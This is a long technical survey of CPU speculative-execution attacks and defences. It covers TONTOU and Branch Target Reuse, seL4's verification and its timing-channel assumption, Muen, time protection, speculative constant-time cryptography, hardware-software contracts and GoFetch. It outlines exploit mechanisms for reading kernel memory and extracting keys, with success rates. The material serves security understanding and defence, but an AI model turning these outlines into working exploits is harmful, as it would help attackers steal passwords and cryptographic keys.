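In August 2026 Trujillo and Yan published an attack on an assumption that most v2 repairs in use share. The repairs clean or isolate the predictor, either once on entry to the kernel or just before each risky branch. Some time always passes before a branch uses the cleaned state, and the repairs assume that nothing hostile happens in that gap. Trujillo and Yan call this assumption implicit and name the class of attack TONTOU, for "time of neutralization to time of use".

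The gap between the cleaning and the return can be only two instructions long. On AMD's older chips, Linux protects each return in the kernel with a routine named saferet. The routine makes a call that puts a safe address on the return stack, adjusts the program's own stack, and returns. Its designers could inspect both instructions in the gap.

Interrupts make it possible to run other code in this gap. An interrupt can arrive at almost any instruction, and the processor then switches to the kernel's interrupt handler. Ordinary programs can set timers that trigger interrupts, with nanosecond resolution. Kernel developers had regarded interrupts as harmless here because the handler is the kernel's own code and would at worst add noise.

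Trujillo and Yan first measured how often an ordinary program could make a timer interrupt land during a short system call. The program repeatedly set a timer and then made the call. With the best settings, the interrupt landed during the call in 97% of attempts on an AMD Zen 2 chip and 99% on a Zen 4, but in 45% and 11% on two Intel chips. Landing it on the few bytes of code in the gap is harder. On the AMD chips, they improved the odds by pushing those instructions out of the cache, so the processor took longer to run them.

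The handler's calls and returns normally balance, so they don't leave an attacker's address on the return stack. On AMD the researchers therefore added Inception, the earlier attack from the table, which can plant an address the attacker chooses while the handler runs. When the handler finishes, the kernel's return speculatively goes to that address. In a test with a prepared kernel module, this worked in 0.75% of tries on the Zen 2 and in none on the Zen 4.

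A success rate below one per cent is enough, because the attacker can try again. The full attack on Zen 2 read arbitrary kernel memory at 5.47 bytes per second with 91.97% accuracy, on a system with current defences on. In 5 of 10 attempts it found the file that holds the scrambled root password, which took 18 minutes. The exploit is for Linux, and the attacker must already be able to run an unprivileged program on the machine.

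On Intel chips, Trujillo and Yan used the handler's normal activity to disturb the branch history in the same way before a training branch and before the victim branch. This caused mispredictions in 0.037% of tries on one chip and 0.22% on another, against two different defences. The researchers supplied the vulnerable code and lengthened the gap themselves, so the result falls well short of a working theft of data. Raptor Lake, an older Intel chip, has the same hardware defence as the newer Arrow Lake chip, under the same name, but showed no mispredictions. Trujillo and Yan suspect that the two generations implement it differently. An operating system that switches the defence on would get no indication of any such difference.

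Trujillo and Yan informed AMD and Intel of the behaviour in February 2026, and both confirmed it. AMD planned a patch to the Linux kernel and, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Spectre v2 mitigations*, connected the problem with Linux's implementation of saferet. Intel paid the researchers a bonus but saw no need for a repair, because in its view exploitability "depends on many factors" and its existing guidance covers the case. Trujillo and Yan object that the guidance does not mention interrupts and that Linux's default defences do not stop the technique. Arm classed the technique as "passive leakage", which it does not actively protect against. Administrators can check Linux's protection against Inception in a status file, but the file's documentation did not mention interrupts either when The Hacker News checked on 6 August.

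### Branch Target Reuse: predictions for deleted code

JIT compilers constantly write new machine code, delete it, and write other code in the same place. Processors ensure that a program never officially runs the old instructions after such a change, but they do not necessarily remove the old entries from the branch target buffer. In September 2026, VUSec published Branch Target Reuse, an attack that exploits these leftover entries.

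The attacker first gets a JIT engine to create some code and runs it, so that the predictor records its starting address. The attacker then has the engine delete that code and put new code partly in the same memory. At the next jump, the processor speculatively goes to the old starting address, which is now in the middle of the new code. Instructions on x86 vary in length, so the same bytes can form different instructions if the processor starts reading at a different point. This lets an attacker hide a gadget in a list of harmless-looking constants.

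The Linux kernel has a JIT engine for classic BPF, a small language in which ordinary programs can write filters for the kernel to run, for example to restrict their own system calls. VUSec's exploit installs one filter, removes it, and installs another in its place. On recent Intel chips, it then reads kernel memory at 8 bytes per second with the default defences active. That is slow, but the attacker can follow the kernel's list of processes to the one that holds the root password hash and needs to read little else. VUSec also defeated an optional setting that scrambles constants in such filters. Linuxiac points out that a common precaution, turning off the newer and more powerful extended BPF for ordinary users, does not help because programs such as Docker and Chrome still use the classic kind.

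Press reports disagree about the attack's speed. TechRadar's *Notorious Spectre CPU vulnerability returns hitting JIT engines via side channel attacks* gives 5.7 and 5.4 KB/s for two Intel designs, some 700 times VUSec's own figure of 8 bytes per second. IlSoftware.it's *Spectre colpisce ancora Linux* repeats VUSec's figure and adds that recovering the hash took three minutes on average on one design and five on the other. In three minutes, the attack would read about 1,400 bytes at the slower rate and about a megabyte at the faster one. The slower rate fits VUSec's description of an attack that only has to read a small amount of data.

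The other two targets held up better, partly by luck. In Firefox's JavaScript engine, stale predictions survived the deletion and reuse of code. VUSec estimates a leak of tens of bytes per second, but a complete attack from a web page would need further work. GraalVM, Oracle's system for running programs in several languages, has a sandbox hardened against Spectre, which masks every memory address that untrusted code uses. VUSec's code speculatively jumped to a point just after the masking and read memory outside the sandbox. The engine's own compiling and clearing of memory wiped the predictions too early for a full exploit, but VUSec does not regard this as a fundamental obstacle. The masking is a sound defence against v1 as long as execution enters the code at the beginning, an assumption that a v2 attack breaks.

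Phoronix's *Branch Target Reuse, BTR* reports that VUSec found the predictor behaviour on every Intel, AMD and Arm chip it tested, although the complete exploits are for Linux on Intel. Hardware vendors replied that software should use the barrier that chips already have for this purpose. Linux now issues the barrier on all cores when a new filter reuses an earlier filter's memory. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-64507* (2026), a copy of the kernel's vulnerability notice, shows that Linux published this repair in July, two months before the attack became public. Oracle randomises where its engine places code. Mozilla considered the barrier for Firefox but decided to concentrate on site isolation instead.

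Linux's repair uses the same kind of barrier that turned out to be incomplete in 2024. The repair protects against stale predictions only if the chip erases what the barrier is supposed to erase, and kernel developers cannot check that by reading their own code.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Every leak rate given here comes from researchers attacking their own machines. There is little public evidence about criminals or spies using these techniques. In its August 2026 announcement *TONTOU*, Intel said it had not observed a real-world end-to-end attack on its processors. That statement covers one technique and one vendor, and the working exploit for that technique runs on AMD.

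There are practical reasons to think such attacks are rare. Most require the attacker to be running code on the victim's machine already, and someone in that position will often find an ordinary software bug easier to use. The attacker also has to tailor the attack to a particular chip and often to a version of the operating system. The TONTOU exploit would take more than forty years to copy 8 GB of memory, so it is useful only for stealing a few particular bytes, such as a password hash or a key. Attacks are more likely on cloud servers and in browsers, because these routinely run strangers' code.

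The lack of reported attacks adds little to this, because ordinary logs would not show an attack and nobody can tell from a stolen key how it was stolen.

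## seL4, a proved kernel on hardware that leaks

seL4 is a kernel, much smaller than Linux, that a research group in Sydney began in 2004. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that it is correct, which Linux lacks. seL4 still needed a repair for Meltdown in 2018, and programs running on it could attack one another through Spectre.

### A kernel small enough to prove

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it keeps only essential functions in privileged mode and leaves the rest, including device drivers, to ordinary programs. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, give the motive: a bug in privileged code can cause arbitrary damage, so there should be as little of that code as possible. seL4 has on the order of 10,000 lines. To use a piece of memory or send a message, a program must hold a capability, a token that grants the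 authority to do so.

The proofs connect three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification states in formal logic what each request does. The C code is what the programmers wrote, and the binary is the list of machine instructions that a compiler produces from it. If B(X) stands for all the behaviours that description X allows, the proofs establish that

B(binary) ⊆ B(C code) ⊆ B(specification).

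Any property that holds for every behaviour in the specification therefore holds for every behaviour of the binary. *10 Years seL4* (microkerneldude, 2019), a post on the blog of seL4 co-designer Gernot Heiser, dates each step. In 2009 the team finished proving that the C code matches the specification, a property called functional correctness. This proof rules out attacks that exploit programming errors, for example through malformed inputs or stack overflows. The team wrote most of it by hand in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof.

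A proof linking the C code to the binary followed in 2013. Automatic tools compare the compiler's output with the C code, so a faulty or sabotaged compiler can no longer undermine the result, as microkerneldude's *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) explains. Klein and colleagues note that this step relies partly on automatic solvers outside Isabelle/HOL, so the chain of proofs is not strictly one theorem in one system.

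Correct code is of little use if the specification permits something dangerous, and two more theorems address this. The integrity theorem of 2011 shows that no program can change data without authority. The confidentiality theorem of 2013 shows that no program can learn data without authority, provided the system's designer has configured seL4 as a separation kernel, which divides the machine into partitions that communicate only in permitted ways.

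Confidentiality is harder to state because it involves comparing different runs. Two machine states are equivalent for a program if everything the program is allowed to observe is the same in both. Roughly, the theorem is that if two runs start in equivalent states and differ only in data that the program has no authority to read, their states stay equivalent for that program. The comparison covers values in memory, registers and the kernel's own records, but not how long anything took. Heiser's post states that the formalism "has no notion of time".

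### An assumption the team knew to be false

The seL4 project lists the assumptions behind its proofs in *What the Proofs Assume*. Some concern code that the proofs don't cover, which consists of about 340 lines of Arm assembly and about 1,200 lines of startup code. Others concern the hardware. The chip must work as the formal model predicts, the kernel must manage the caches and the TLB correctly, and no device with direct access to memory may overwrite the kernel. For virtual memory, the team proved that the kernel meets a set of conditions, but readers have to trust that the set is complete.

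Confidentiality alone depends on one further assumption, that the hardware model captures every relevant information channel. The seL4 project says of this assumption, "We know this not to be the case." Two states can be equivalent in the model while the caches of the real chip differ, because the model's definition of equivalence does not compare caches. The proof remains valid, but its conclusion holds only for the channels in the model. In practice, these include storage channels inside the kernel, which leak through stored values, but not timing channels.

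This page is undated, but the team had disclosed most of the list well before 2018. Klein and colleagues wrote in 2014 that they assumed the correctness of the assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware, and that the confidentiality theorem needed additional hardware assumptions.

Two members of the team, Qian Ge and Heiser, had also measured the gap. They published their paper, "Your Processor Leaks Information – and There's Nothing You Can Do About It", in September 2017, four months before Spectre and Meltdown became public. According to the summary in *Crisis*, a post by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, the instructions that manufacturers provide for clearing caches did not fully isolate programs. Operating system developers could not prevent timing leaks until manufacturers specified the timing behaviour of their chips.

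### From "nothing for us to do" to a repair

In *x86 kernel address space side channels*, a post to the seL4 mailing list on 25 December 2017, Richardson (2017) asked about the KAISER patches that Linux was adopting. He doubted that they mattered for seL4, because he could not think of much an attacker would learn by probing the kernel's region of memory.

Adrian Danis, the lead kernel engineer, agreed on 2 January 2018. He wrote that Linux relied on hiding the kernel's location because it ran untrustworthy code in kernel mode, whereas seL4 did not have the kind of bugs that such hiding makes harder to exploit. There was therefore "nothing for us to do" about hiding the kernel's location. He added that learning what another process is doing by probing the processor's hidden state was a known problem with no practical solution on current hardware.

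The answer was sound given what was public. Intel's engineers had presented the patches as a defence against attacks on kernel addresses, and a kernel that does not hide its address is no less secure when someone finds it. On 3 January, Alex Elsayed pointed the seL4 mailing list (2018) to a demonstration in which an ordinary program read a value from the Linux kernel's table of system calls. Another member suspected that the leak exposed random memory. Elsayed replied that the program had been given the address and had returned the right contents, so an attacker could choose what to read.

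Elsayed argued the next day, in an exchange with van Gelderen (2018) in *x86 kernel address space side channels*, that Spectre was the more severe attack because separating the page tables stops Meltdown, while software could not feasibly flush the branch target buffer.

Trustworthy Systems then published its own assessment. Meltdown affected seL4, and a user thread could use Spectre to attack the kernel. Asked whether one user thread could attack another, Trustworthy Systems answered "an unequivocal yes". Like Linux, seL4 and some related kernels reserved a protected region for themselves in every address space. The developers of Fiasco.OC, another kernel in the L4 family, planned to move it to its own address space on Intel chips, according to Matthias in *L4Re and Meltdown / Spectre attacks*. Genode's *Side-channel attacks (Meltdown, Spectre)* reports that the developers of Genode, a framework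 for building operating systems, had kept their own kernel in a separate address space until three months earlier, when they adopted the mainstream design.

seL4's repair, the SKIM window (for "Static Kernel Image with Microstate"), is a form of kernel page-table isolation. The team expected the repair to cost seL4 more than it cost conventional kernels. Programs on a microkernel do much of their work by sending messages to each other, so the processor changes address spaces more often to begin with.

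Mcleod announced in *seL4 8.0.0 and CAmkES camkes-3.2.0 release* that the team was holding back the Meltdown and Spectre patches from version 8.0.0 until it had verified them. They arrived in version 9.0.0 on 11 April 2018. According to the release notes (seL4, 2018), users building the kernel can turn the SKIM window on or off depending on whether their hardware is vulnerable. The default Spectre fix protects the kernel but does not stop user processes from exploiting each other. To prevent this, the release added options to issue a branch prediction barrier and flush the return stack at each switch between processes.

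Neither option covers the bounds-check attack. Trustworthy Systems told developers that they would have to add speculation barriers to their own programs, because the kernel cannot intervene there. This limits what any kernel, however correct, can guarantee about the programs running on it.

seL4's status table marks the Meltdown and Spectre repairs as unverified in version 9.0.0, despite the earlier announcement. The team released that version three months before finishing its first proof for 64-bit Intel chips. The proof repository's log, *Commit Graph*, lists changes to that proof "for Meltdown" in July 2018, so the engineers took the repair into account when they completed the proof.

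### Which theorems covered which chips

The formally verified kernel seL4 has separate proofs for each hardware platform, and in January 2018 those proofs were at very different stages.

| Platform | Proofs finished by January 2018 | Attacks that the team confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Armv7 | Functional correctness, binary, integrity, confidentiality | Spectre between user threads |
| Armv7 with support for virtual machines | Functional correctness (April 2017) | Spectre between user threads |
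| 64-bit Intel | None | Meltdown and Spectre |
| 32-bit x86 | None | Meltdown and Spectre |

seL4 (2016), announcing version 4.0.0, had scheduled the 64-bit Intel proof for the first half of 2017. Gerwin Klein announced it in July 2018, and it covered functional correctness only, without the binary or security proofs. Meltdown therefore hit builds of seL4 for which the team had finished no proof. On the Arm side, Neowin's *ARM acknowledges chip vulnerabilities, details fixes* reported that only the Cortex-A75 had the full Meltdown flaw. That core uses the later Armv8 architecture, for which seL4 had no proofs either.

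Spectre also affected Armv7, the platform with the complete set of proofs. On an Armv7 chip, a thread in one partition could use it to obtain a secret belonging to a thread in another, which the confidentiality theorem appears to rule out. The theorem is still true, but it only rules out leaks through the channels in its model. The attack carries the secret through the cache, which the model omits, so the assumption that there are no other channels was false on the real chip.

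The proofs of functional correctness and integrity do not depend on that premise. The kernel still met its specification, and neither attack let a program write to memory without authority. Trustworthy Systems warned that a breach of confidentiality can lead to a breach of integrity, since an attacker who reads a password can then act with its owner's authority. The integrity theorem does not rule this out, because the kernel would receive only authorised requests.

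The proof work also gave seL4 some accidental protection against Spectre v2. The engineers could reason only about a subset of C without function pointers, so the kernel's source contains none, which leaves the attack fewer indirect branches to hijack. Trustworthy Systems called this benefit "entirely coincidental" and said only that it might have hardened the kernel. That caution was justified, because Retbleed later extended the attack to returns, which seL4 still uses.

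### Muen's account of the same attacks

Muen is another small separation kernel, written in SPARK, a programming language designed for formal verification. Its developers published their own assessments in January 2018.

Meltdown did not affect the Muen kernel. Its developers explain that Muen separates its partitions, called subjects, with the processor's support for virtual machines. On entry to the kernel, the processor switches to a different memory layout, so a subject's page tables do not contain the kernel's memory and Muen never relies on the permission bit that Meltdown bypasses. The developers had chosen this design for its simplicity, although it was somewhat slower. A copy of Linux running inside a subject still needed its own fix.

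Rueegsegger's *Impact of Spectre* (2018) lists five conditions that a Spectre attack must meet: the victim can access the secret, its code contains a vulnerable pattern, the attacker can trigger that code, speculation leaves an effect that the attacker can observe, and the attacker can measure time. Rueegsegger then looked for each condition in the kernel. One routine matched the bounds-check pattern. It reads an event number, which should be between 0 and 31, from a 64-bit register set by the caller. The developers, who had not tried to exploit it, fixed it with a mask that removes invalid values. The only indirect jump was in debugging code that the release build leaves out.

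Muen's remaining defences were restrictions it had imposed earlier to limit side channels. Subjects run on a fixed schedule, each on one processor core, and receive only a clock that ticks about once a millisecond. These measures slow leaks, though Mcilroy and colleagues later argued that no clock is coarse enough to prevent them. Rueegsegger also concedes that another device or a cooperating subject might supply a precise clock. He calls it "very unsatisfactory" that one subject can influence another's speculation, since a separation kernel should isolate subjects whatever code they run.

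Muen's assessment also depends on assumptions about the chip. Rueegsegger writes that the branch predictor *should* record only branches the processor has officially completed, and considers an attack on returns infeasible given current understanding. Later attacks on returns showed that such an understanding can quickly become outdated. The protection that hardware virtualisation provides also depends on the chip, as VUSec's Training Solo findings on Intel processors showed.

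### Partitioning time as well as memory

The seL4 team's long-term answer is time protection, a set of kernel mechanisms that stop one partition from affecting how fast another runs. Heiser (2018), in *Stop the Leaks!*, compares it to memory protection, since the kernel enforces it on all programs, well written or not. Time protection requires all hardware state that partitions share to be either divided between them or cleared when the processor switches partitions.

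The kernel can divide large caches by controlling which memory each partition gets. The position of a page in physical memory determines which part of the cache can hold its lines. Pages that compete for the same part have the same "colour", and

number of colours = cache size / (page size × associativity),

where associativity is the number of places in which the cache can put a given line. A 2 MB cache with an associativity of 16 and pages of 4 KB has 32 colours. If two partitions receive pages of different colours, neither can push the other's data out. The kernel's own code and data would still be shared, so each partition gets its own copy of the kernel.

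This does not work for the small structures inside each core, including the nearest caches, the TLB and the branch predictor, so the kernel has to flush them on each switch. How long a flush takes depends on what the previous partition did, so the flush is itself a timing channel. Heiser's design closes this channel by recording the start time, switching and flushing, loading everything needed for the return, and then waiting until a fixed worst-case time has passed. seL4 was well placed for this step because in 2011 its team had worked out upper bounds on how long its kernel operations take.

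Heiser's group measured how much information still passed between partitions after the kernel used every flush the chips offered. The table gives the estimated capacity of each channel before and after flushing. Zero would mean no leak.

| Processor | Nearest data cache | Nearest instruction cache | TLB | Branch target buffer | Branch history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Sandy Bridge | 4.0 → 0.04 | 3.7 → 0.85 | 3.2 → 0.47 | 2.0 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
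| Intel Haswell | 4.7 → 0.43 | 0.46 → 0.36 | 3.2 → 0.18 | 4.1 → 1.6 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Intel Skylake | 3.3 → 0.18 | 0.37 → 0.18 | 2.5 → 0.11 | 1.8 → 1.9 | 1.0 → 1.0 |
| Arm A9 | 5.0 → 0.11 | 4.0 → 1.0 | 0.33 → 0.16 | 1.1 → 0.07 | 1.0 → 0.01 |
| Arm A53 | 2.8 → 0.15 | 4.5 → 0.5 | 3.4 → 0.14 | 1.3 → 0.64 | 1.0 → 0.5 |

Each processor still had at least one channel that the kernel could not close. On the Intel chips, flushing had no effect on the branch history. Intel's microcode update for Spectre closed that channel on Haswell but not on Skylake, and Intel had by then withdrawn the update. The Arm A9 still leaked through its instruction cache. seL4's fullest set of proofs is for the board that uses this core.

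Heiser concluded that manufacturers would have to extend the ISA with a list of shared state and ways to divide or flush it, creating a new contract between hardware and software.

Time protection would not have stopped all the attacks disclosed in January 2018. Heiser presents it in his slides as eliminating the covert channels that both Meltdown and Spectre need. Trustworthy Systems had claimed that partitioning would have hardened systems against Spectre attacks between processes, but not against Meltdown. This narrower claim is more convincing, because a Meltdown attacker makes the forbidden read and times the result within its own partition, so the signal never has to cross a boundary that the kernel enforces.

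The existing formalism does not include timing, so a proof of time protection would have to add it. Heiser proposed doing this without a full theory of time. If a hardware model lists every piece of shared state, the claim that no two partitions can reach the same piece becomes a claim about stored values, a kind of claim the team already knows how to prove. The only clock the waiting step needs is a counter that never decreases and that the kernel can compare with a fixed value.

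The team has not finished adding time protection to seL4. In 2019 Heiser described it as a set of basic mechanisms that they still had to integrate into the kernel, and he thought the verification problem could be solved. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* still lists time protection as an upcoming feature, with work "underway" on formalising the correctness of its mechanisms. The existing theorems now cover more chips. According to seL4's announcement, the engineering company Proofcraft has completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm under the same published assumptions, so this newest proof also excludes timing channels.

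### Whether the proof gave false comfort

The way people spoke about seL4 invited overconfidence. In January, Andronick (2018) gave a talk titled *seL4*, with the subtitle "verified OS kernel protects against cyber attacks". Few people outside the field would have asked which attacks or which chip the claim covered, or known that the Intel build had no finished proof.

That is a guess about audiences, and Trustworthy Systems' assessment describes no user who relied on a theorem and lost data. But the same pattern continued after the attacks. In 2021 Heiser's blog still described the kernel as "provably secure in a very strong sense", and seL4's *Fact Sheet* claims no violations of verified properties since 2009. The *Fact Sheet*'s claim is defensible, because Meltdown affected a platform without proofs and Spectre used a channel outside the model, but it does not mean that users' keys were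 safe from these attacks.

The seL4 team has also warned against this misreading. In *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?*, Andronick tells users that downloading seL4 does not give them a verified kernel, because only some configurations have proofs and every proof has assumptions and a scope. The team also says more generally that formal proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

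Because seL4's assumptions were written down, it was easy to see which guarantees the attacks affected. The project's page lists seven assumptions, and Spectre contradicts the one about information channels, which only the confidentiality theorem uses. Nobody had to re-examine hundreds of thousands of lines of proof. The makers of the browser sandboxes and static analysers that Spectre defeated had no comparable list, so they had to work out what they had been relying on.

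The list was less useful for judging how serious the damage would be. Its line about timing channels doesn't distinguish between an attacker who can learn which cache lines a program touched and one who can read the program's memory. Danis knew that the hidden state leaked and said so in the message where he concluded that there was nothing to do. The Muen developers found the weak points in their own small kernel within weeks by reading its source and binary, so seL4's small size probably also contributed to its quick diagnosis.

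On balance, the record suggests that seL4's proofs, read with their list of assumptions, do not give false comfort, at least to readers who check which platform a proof covers. seL4's *Verified Configurations* still lists only functional correctness for 64-bit Intel chips, so a user who runs seL4 on an Intel server has no confidentiality theorem, not even one that excludes timing channels.

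## Constant-time cryptography and contracts for speculative hardware

The model behind seL4's confidentiality theorem leaves out timing. Researchers had known since the 1990s that an attacker can recover keys by timing encryption software, so cryptographers had found a way to include timing in their models. The cryptographers' proofs still did not cover speculative execution.

### Code whose timing does not depend on secrets

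In constant-time code, no branch or memory address depends on a secret, and no secret is passed to an instruction whose duration varies with its inputs, such as division on Reineke's toy processor. Despite the name, such code may take longer on a longer message if the length is public.

Programmers follow the rule by replacing branches that depend on secrets with arithmetic. Suppose a program should copy `b` into `a` only if a secret bit is 1. An `if` statement would leak the bit. The constant-time version computes a mask `m`, which is all ones if the bit is 1 and all zeros otherwise, and sets `a` to `a XOR (m AND (a XOR b))`. It runs the same instructions on the same addresses whatever the bit is. The GnuPG routine that Yarom and Falkner attacked broke this rule because it multiplied only when a bit of the key was 1.

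Proving that a program is constant-time requires a leakage model, which specifies what an observer can see while the program runs. In the usual model, the observer sees the outcome of every branch and the address of every read and write, but not the values read or written. The sequence of these observations in a run is called a trace. A program is constant-time if any two runs with the same public inputs produce the same trace, even if their secrets differ. Reineke describes how the tool ct-verif checks this. It joins two copies of the program into one, gives them equal public inputs and arbitrary secrets, and uses an automatic solver to show that their observations always match.

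The model does not need to describe the cache. Cauligi, Disselkoen and colleagues point out in *Constant-Time Foundations for the New Spectre Era* (2019) that any rule for evicting cache lines can be written as a function of the sequence of observations. Two runs with the same sequence therefore leave the cache in the same state, so one proof covers every cache design of this kind.

### A program that passes the check and leaks a key

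Cauligi and colleagues illustrate the gap with a three-line program, which in C-like notation reads:

```
if (r < 4) {
    t = A[r];
    u = B[t];
}
```

The public array `A` occupies addresses 40 to 43, the public array `B` addresses 44 to 47, and a secret key addresses 48 to 51. Suppose the attacker sets `r` to 9. When the program runs in order, it skips both reads, and its trace is one failed check. The trace is the same for every key, so the program is constant-time.

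If the processor predicts that the check will pass, the first read goes to address 49, which holds the second byte of the key. The second read goes to address 44 plus that byte, which is 144 if the byte is 100 and 244 if it is 200. The two runs therefore differ in an address, which the attacker can find by timing the cache. The proof is correct, but it compares only the instructions that the program officially executes, and the chip also runs others.

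Cauligi and colleagues built a prototype tool, Pitchfork, that follows mispredicted paths, and used it to find leaks in code from the deployed cryptographic libraries libsodium, OpenSSL and curve25519-donna. An attacker may not be able to exploit these leaks in practice. The researchers also report that OpenSSL's developers had changed their security model to exclude "physical system side channels".

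### Speculative constant-time

Cauligi and colleagues repaired the definition with a model in which the attacker issues directives that determine which way the processor guesses at each branch and when it executes each waiting instruction. The observations include those produced by instructions that the processor later discards.

Write *C* ≃ *C*′ for two starting states that agree on all public data, and *O*(*C*, *D*) for the observations that follow from state *C* under directives *D*. A program is speculative constant-time if

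*O*(*C*, *D*) = *O*(*C*′, *D*) for all *C* ≃ *C*′ and all *D*.

Ordinary constant-time is the special case in which *D* runs every instruction in order. Since the definition covers all directives, a proof holds for any branch predictor that does not itself leak secrets. Cauligi and colleagues believed all practical hardware met this condition.

*High-Assurance Cryptography in the Spectre Era* (Barthe, Cauligi and colleagues, 2021) applied this definition to Jasmin, a language for writing fast cryptographic code with machine-checked proofs. The paper covers a processor's wrong guesses about branches and about memory. For example, a program might write a secret to a memory slot, overwrite it with a public value and then read the slot. If the processor wrongly guesses that the second write went elsewhere, it can read the old secret and use it as an address.

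Their method first checks that the program never reads outside its own arrays, even on a wrongly predicted path, and then that nothing an attacker can observe depends on a secret. Following every possible rollback would take a lot of computation, so they proved that it is enough to examine runs that stop as soon as the processor detects a wrong guess.

The result depends on assumptions about the chip. A fence, an instruction that makes the processor wait for earlier instructions to finish, must stop speculation. The processor must not guess the condition of a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. Barthe and colleagues leave out Spectre v2 because Jasmin programs contain no indirect jumps. For other software, they point to the manufacturers' fixes, which researchers have since broken several times. They also warn that unprotected code in the same process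 could still leak the key.

### What the protection cost

The simplest protection is to put a fence after every branch. Barthe and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on the widely used hash function SHA-256, in which fences around the conditional jumps of the main loop cut performance by nearly 60%.

Protections slow code much less when they are placed carefully. The TLS 1.3 protocol, which secures web traffic, can use ChaCha20 to encrypt data and Poly1305 to detect tampering. Protected ChaCha20 was slightly slower than the unprotected version in ordinary code, and about equally fast on medium and long messages in code that used the processor's vector instructions. Poly1305 was considerably slower with a fence in every round of its main loop, but a version with conditional moves was competitive with OpenSSL.

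That loop reads 16 bytes of the message in each round while at least 16 remain. If the processor wrongly guesses *k* times that the loop should continue, it reads up to 16*k* bytes past the end. The faster repair checks the remaining length in each round with two conditional moves. If fewer than 16 bytes remain, they reset the position to the start of the message and the length to 16. This never happens on the correct path, so the result is unchanged, and on a wrong path the processor only rereads the message. One fence before the loop ensures that the message has at least 16 bytes.

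Barthe and colleagues took their measurements on a single core of an idle laptop-class Intel chip, and they call their figures a lower bound because fences add more overhead on a busy machine. They also tested only two algorithms, both with simple control flow. Later work is consistent with these results, however. In *Protecting Cryptographic Code Against Spectre-RSB*, Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues (2025) address mispredicted returns and report that support in the programming language is enough to protect cryptographic code with minimal overhead.

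### Contracts between the chip and the program

Software that meets the speculative constant-time requirement protects a key only if the chip it runs on leaks no more than the leakage model allows. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) proposed stating that condition as a contract, which extends the instruction set architecture (ISA) with a list of what each instruction may reveal.

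Let *T*(σ) be the trace that the contract assigns to a program started in state σ, and *H*(σ) what an attacker can observe on the real chip. The chip satisfies the contract if, for every program and every pair of starting states,

*T*(σ) = *T*(σ′) implies *H*(σ) = *H*(σ′).

A program is secure under the contract if *T*(σ) = *T*(σ′) whenever σ and σ′ differ only in secrets. Together, the two conditions mean that an attacker on that chip learns nothing about the secrets. The hardware designer can prove one and the programmer the other, without seeing each other's work. The assumption in the conditional guarantee is now a precise statement that someone can check.

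For example, Reineke's toy processor divides faster when the divisor is 0 or 1. It satisfies a contract under which every division reveals its divisor. It violates one that reveals only the number being divided, because dividing 0 by 0 takes 1 cycle and dividing 0 by 42 takes 32, though both give the same contract trace. Under the first contract, a program may divide a secret by 7 but not 7 by a secret.

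A contract that lets the chip reveal more is easier for hardware designers to meet and harder for programmers to work with. Guarnieri and colleagues compared several contracts on a simplified model of a processor:

| What the chip may reveal | Processors that satisfy it in the model | What it means for software |
|---|---|---|
| Branches and addresses on the correct path | Simple in-order processors | Ordinary constant-time code is safe |
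| Branches and addresses on correct and mispredicted paths | Speculative processors, with or without the proposed hardware protections | Cryptographic code must be speculative constant-time |
| Branches, addresses and loaded values, but only on the correct path | Speculative processors with the proposed protections | A sandbox needs only its bounds checks |

Even with the proposed protections, speculative processors do not satisfy the first contract. These protections delay either speculative loads or the instructions that depend on speculatively loaded data, so a sandboxed program cannot use a misprediction to read forbidden memory. A cryptographic program, however, loads its key legitimately, before any misprediction. If the processor then mispredicts a branch and uses the key as an address, delaying only the instructions that depend on speculatively loaded data does not prevent the leak.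 Delaying every speculative load prevents it, but Guarnieri and colleagues found that even this does not make ordinary constant-time code safe in general.

### What vendors had promised by 2026

Arm, Intel and the designers of RISC-V, an open instruction set, have promised that some instructions, but not all, take the same time whatever data they process. On Arm and Intel chips, a program has to switch on a mode to get this behavior. Arm calls its mode Data-Independent Timing (DIT), and Intel calls its mode Data Operand Independent Timing (DOIT). RISC-V chips that support the Zkt or Zvkt extensions always behave this way.

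These promises provide the guarantee that HACL\* had wrongly assumed for multiplication, but they do not cover Spectre. Reineke notes that the ISAs do not rule out timing differences caused by speculative execution. How to express the vendors' promises as precise contracts is still an open research question.

Proof that a chip keeps a contract exists only for much simpler hardware. One tool, LeaVe, verified three small open-source processors. Commercial designs are closed to outside researchers, and Reineke thinks they are probably too complex for even their owners to verify with current methods. Researchers instead test these chips from outside, which can reveal violations of a contract but cannot prove that there are none. A testing tool generates a program and two inputs that should look identical under the contract, runs the program on each, and compares the traces left in the cache.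 One such tool, Revizor, has found previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors.

### GoFetch and the problem of an incomplete list

*GoFetch*, published by Chen, Wang and colleagues in March 2024, describes an attack that extracts keys from constant-time code without any mispredicted branch. The attack exploits a prefetcher in Apple's M-series processors. A prefetcher loads data into the cache before the program requests it. Ordinary prefetchers predict which addresses to load from those the program has already used, which in constant-time code do not depend on secrets. Apple's also examines the data itself, and if a value looks like a memory address, it fetches the data at that address.

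The attacker runs an ordinary program on the same machine and can ask the victim to use its key on inputs the attacker chooses. Suppose the victim stores *y* = *s* XOR *x*, where *s* is a secret and *x* is an input.

1. The attacker guesses some bits of *s* and chooses *x* so that *y* looks like an address only if the guess is right.
2. The victim computes *y*, stores it and later loads it, all in constant time.
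3. If *y* looks like an address, the prefetcher fetches the data there into the cache.
4. The attacker detects this by timing the cache, then moves on to the next bits.

Chen and colleagues recovered keys from four constant-time implementations: OpenSSL's Diffie-Hellman key exchange, Go's RSA decryption, and CRYSTALS-Kyber and CRYSTALS-Dilithium, two schemes designed to withstand quantum computers. Making these programs speculative constant-time would not have protected them from the prefetcher, because that definition covers only the addresses that a program's own instructions use, on correct or mispredicted paths.

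An earlier study, Augury, had reported that this prefetcher became active only when a program went through an array of addresses and loaded the data at each one, which cryptographic code rarely does. Chen and colleagues found that loading a single value was enough to activate it.

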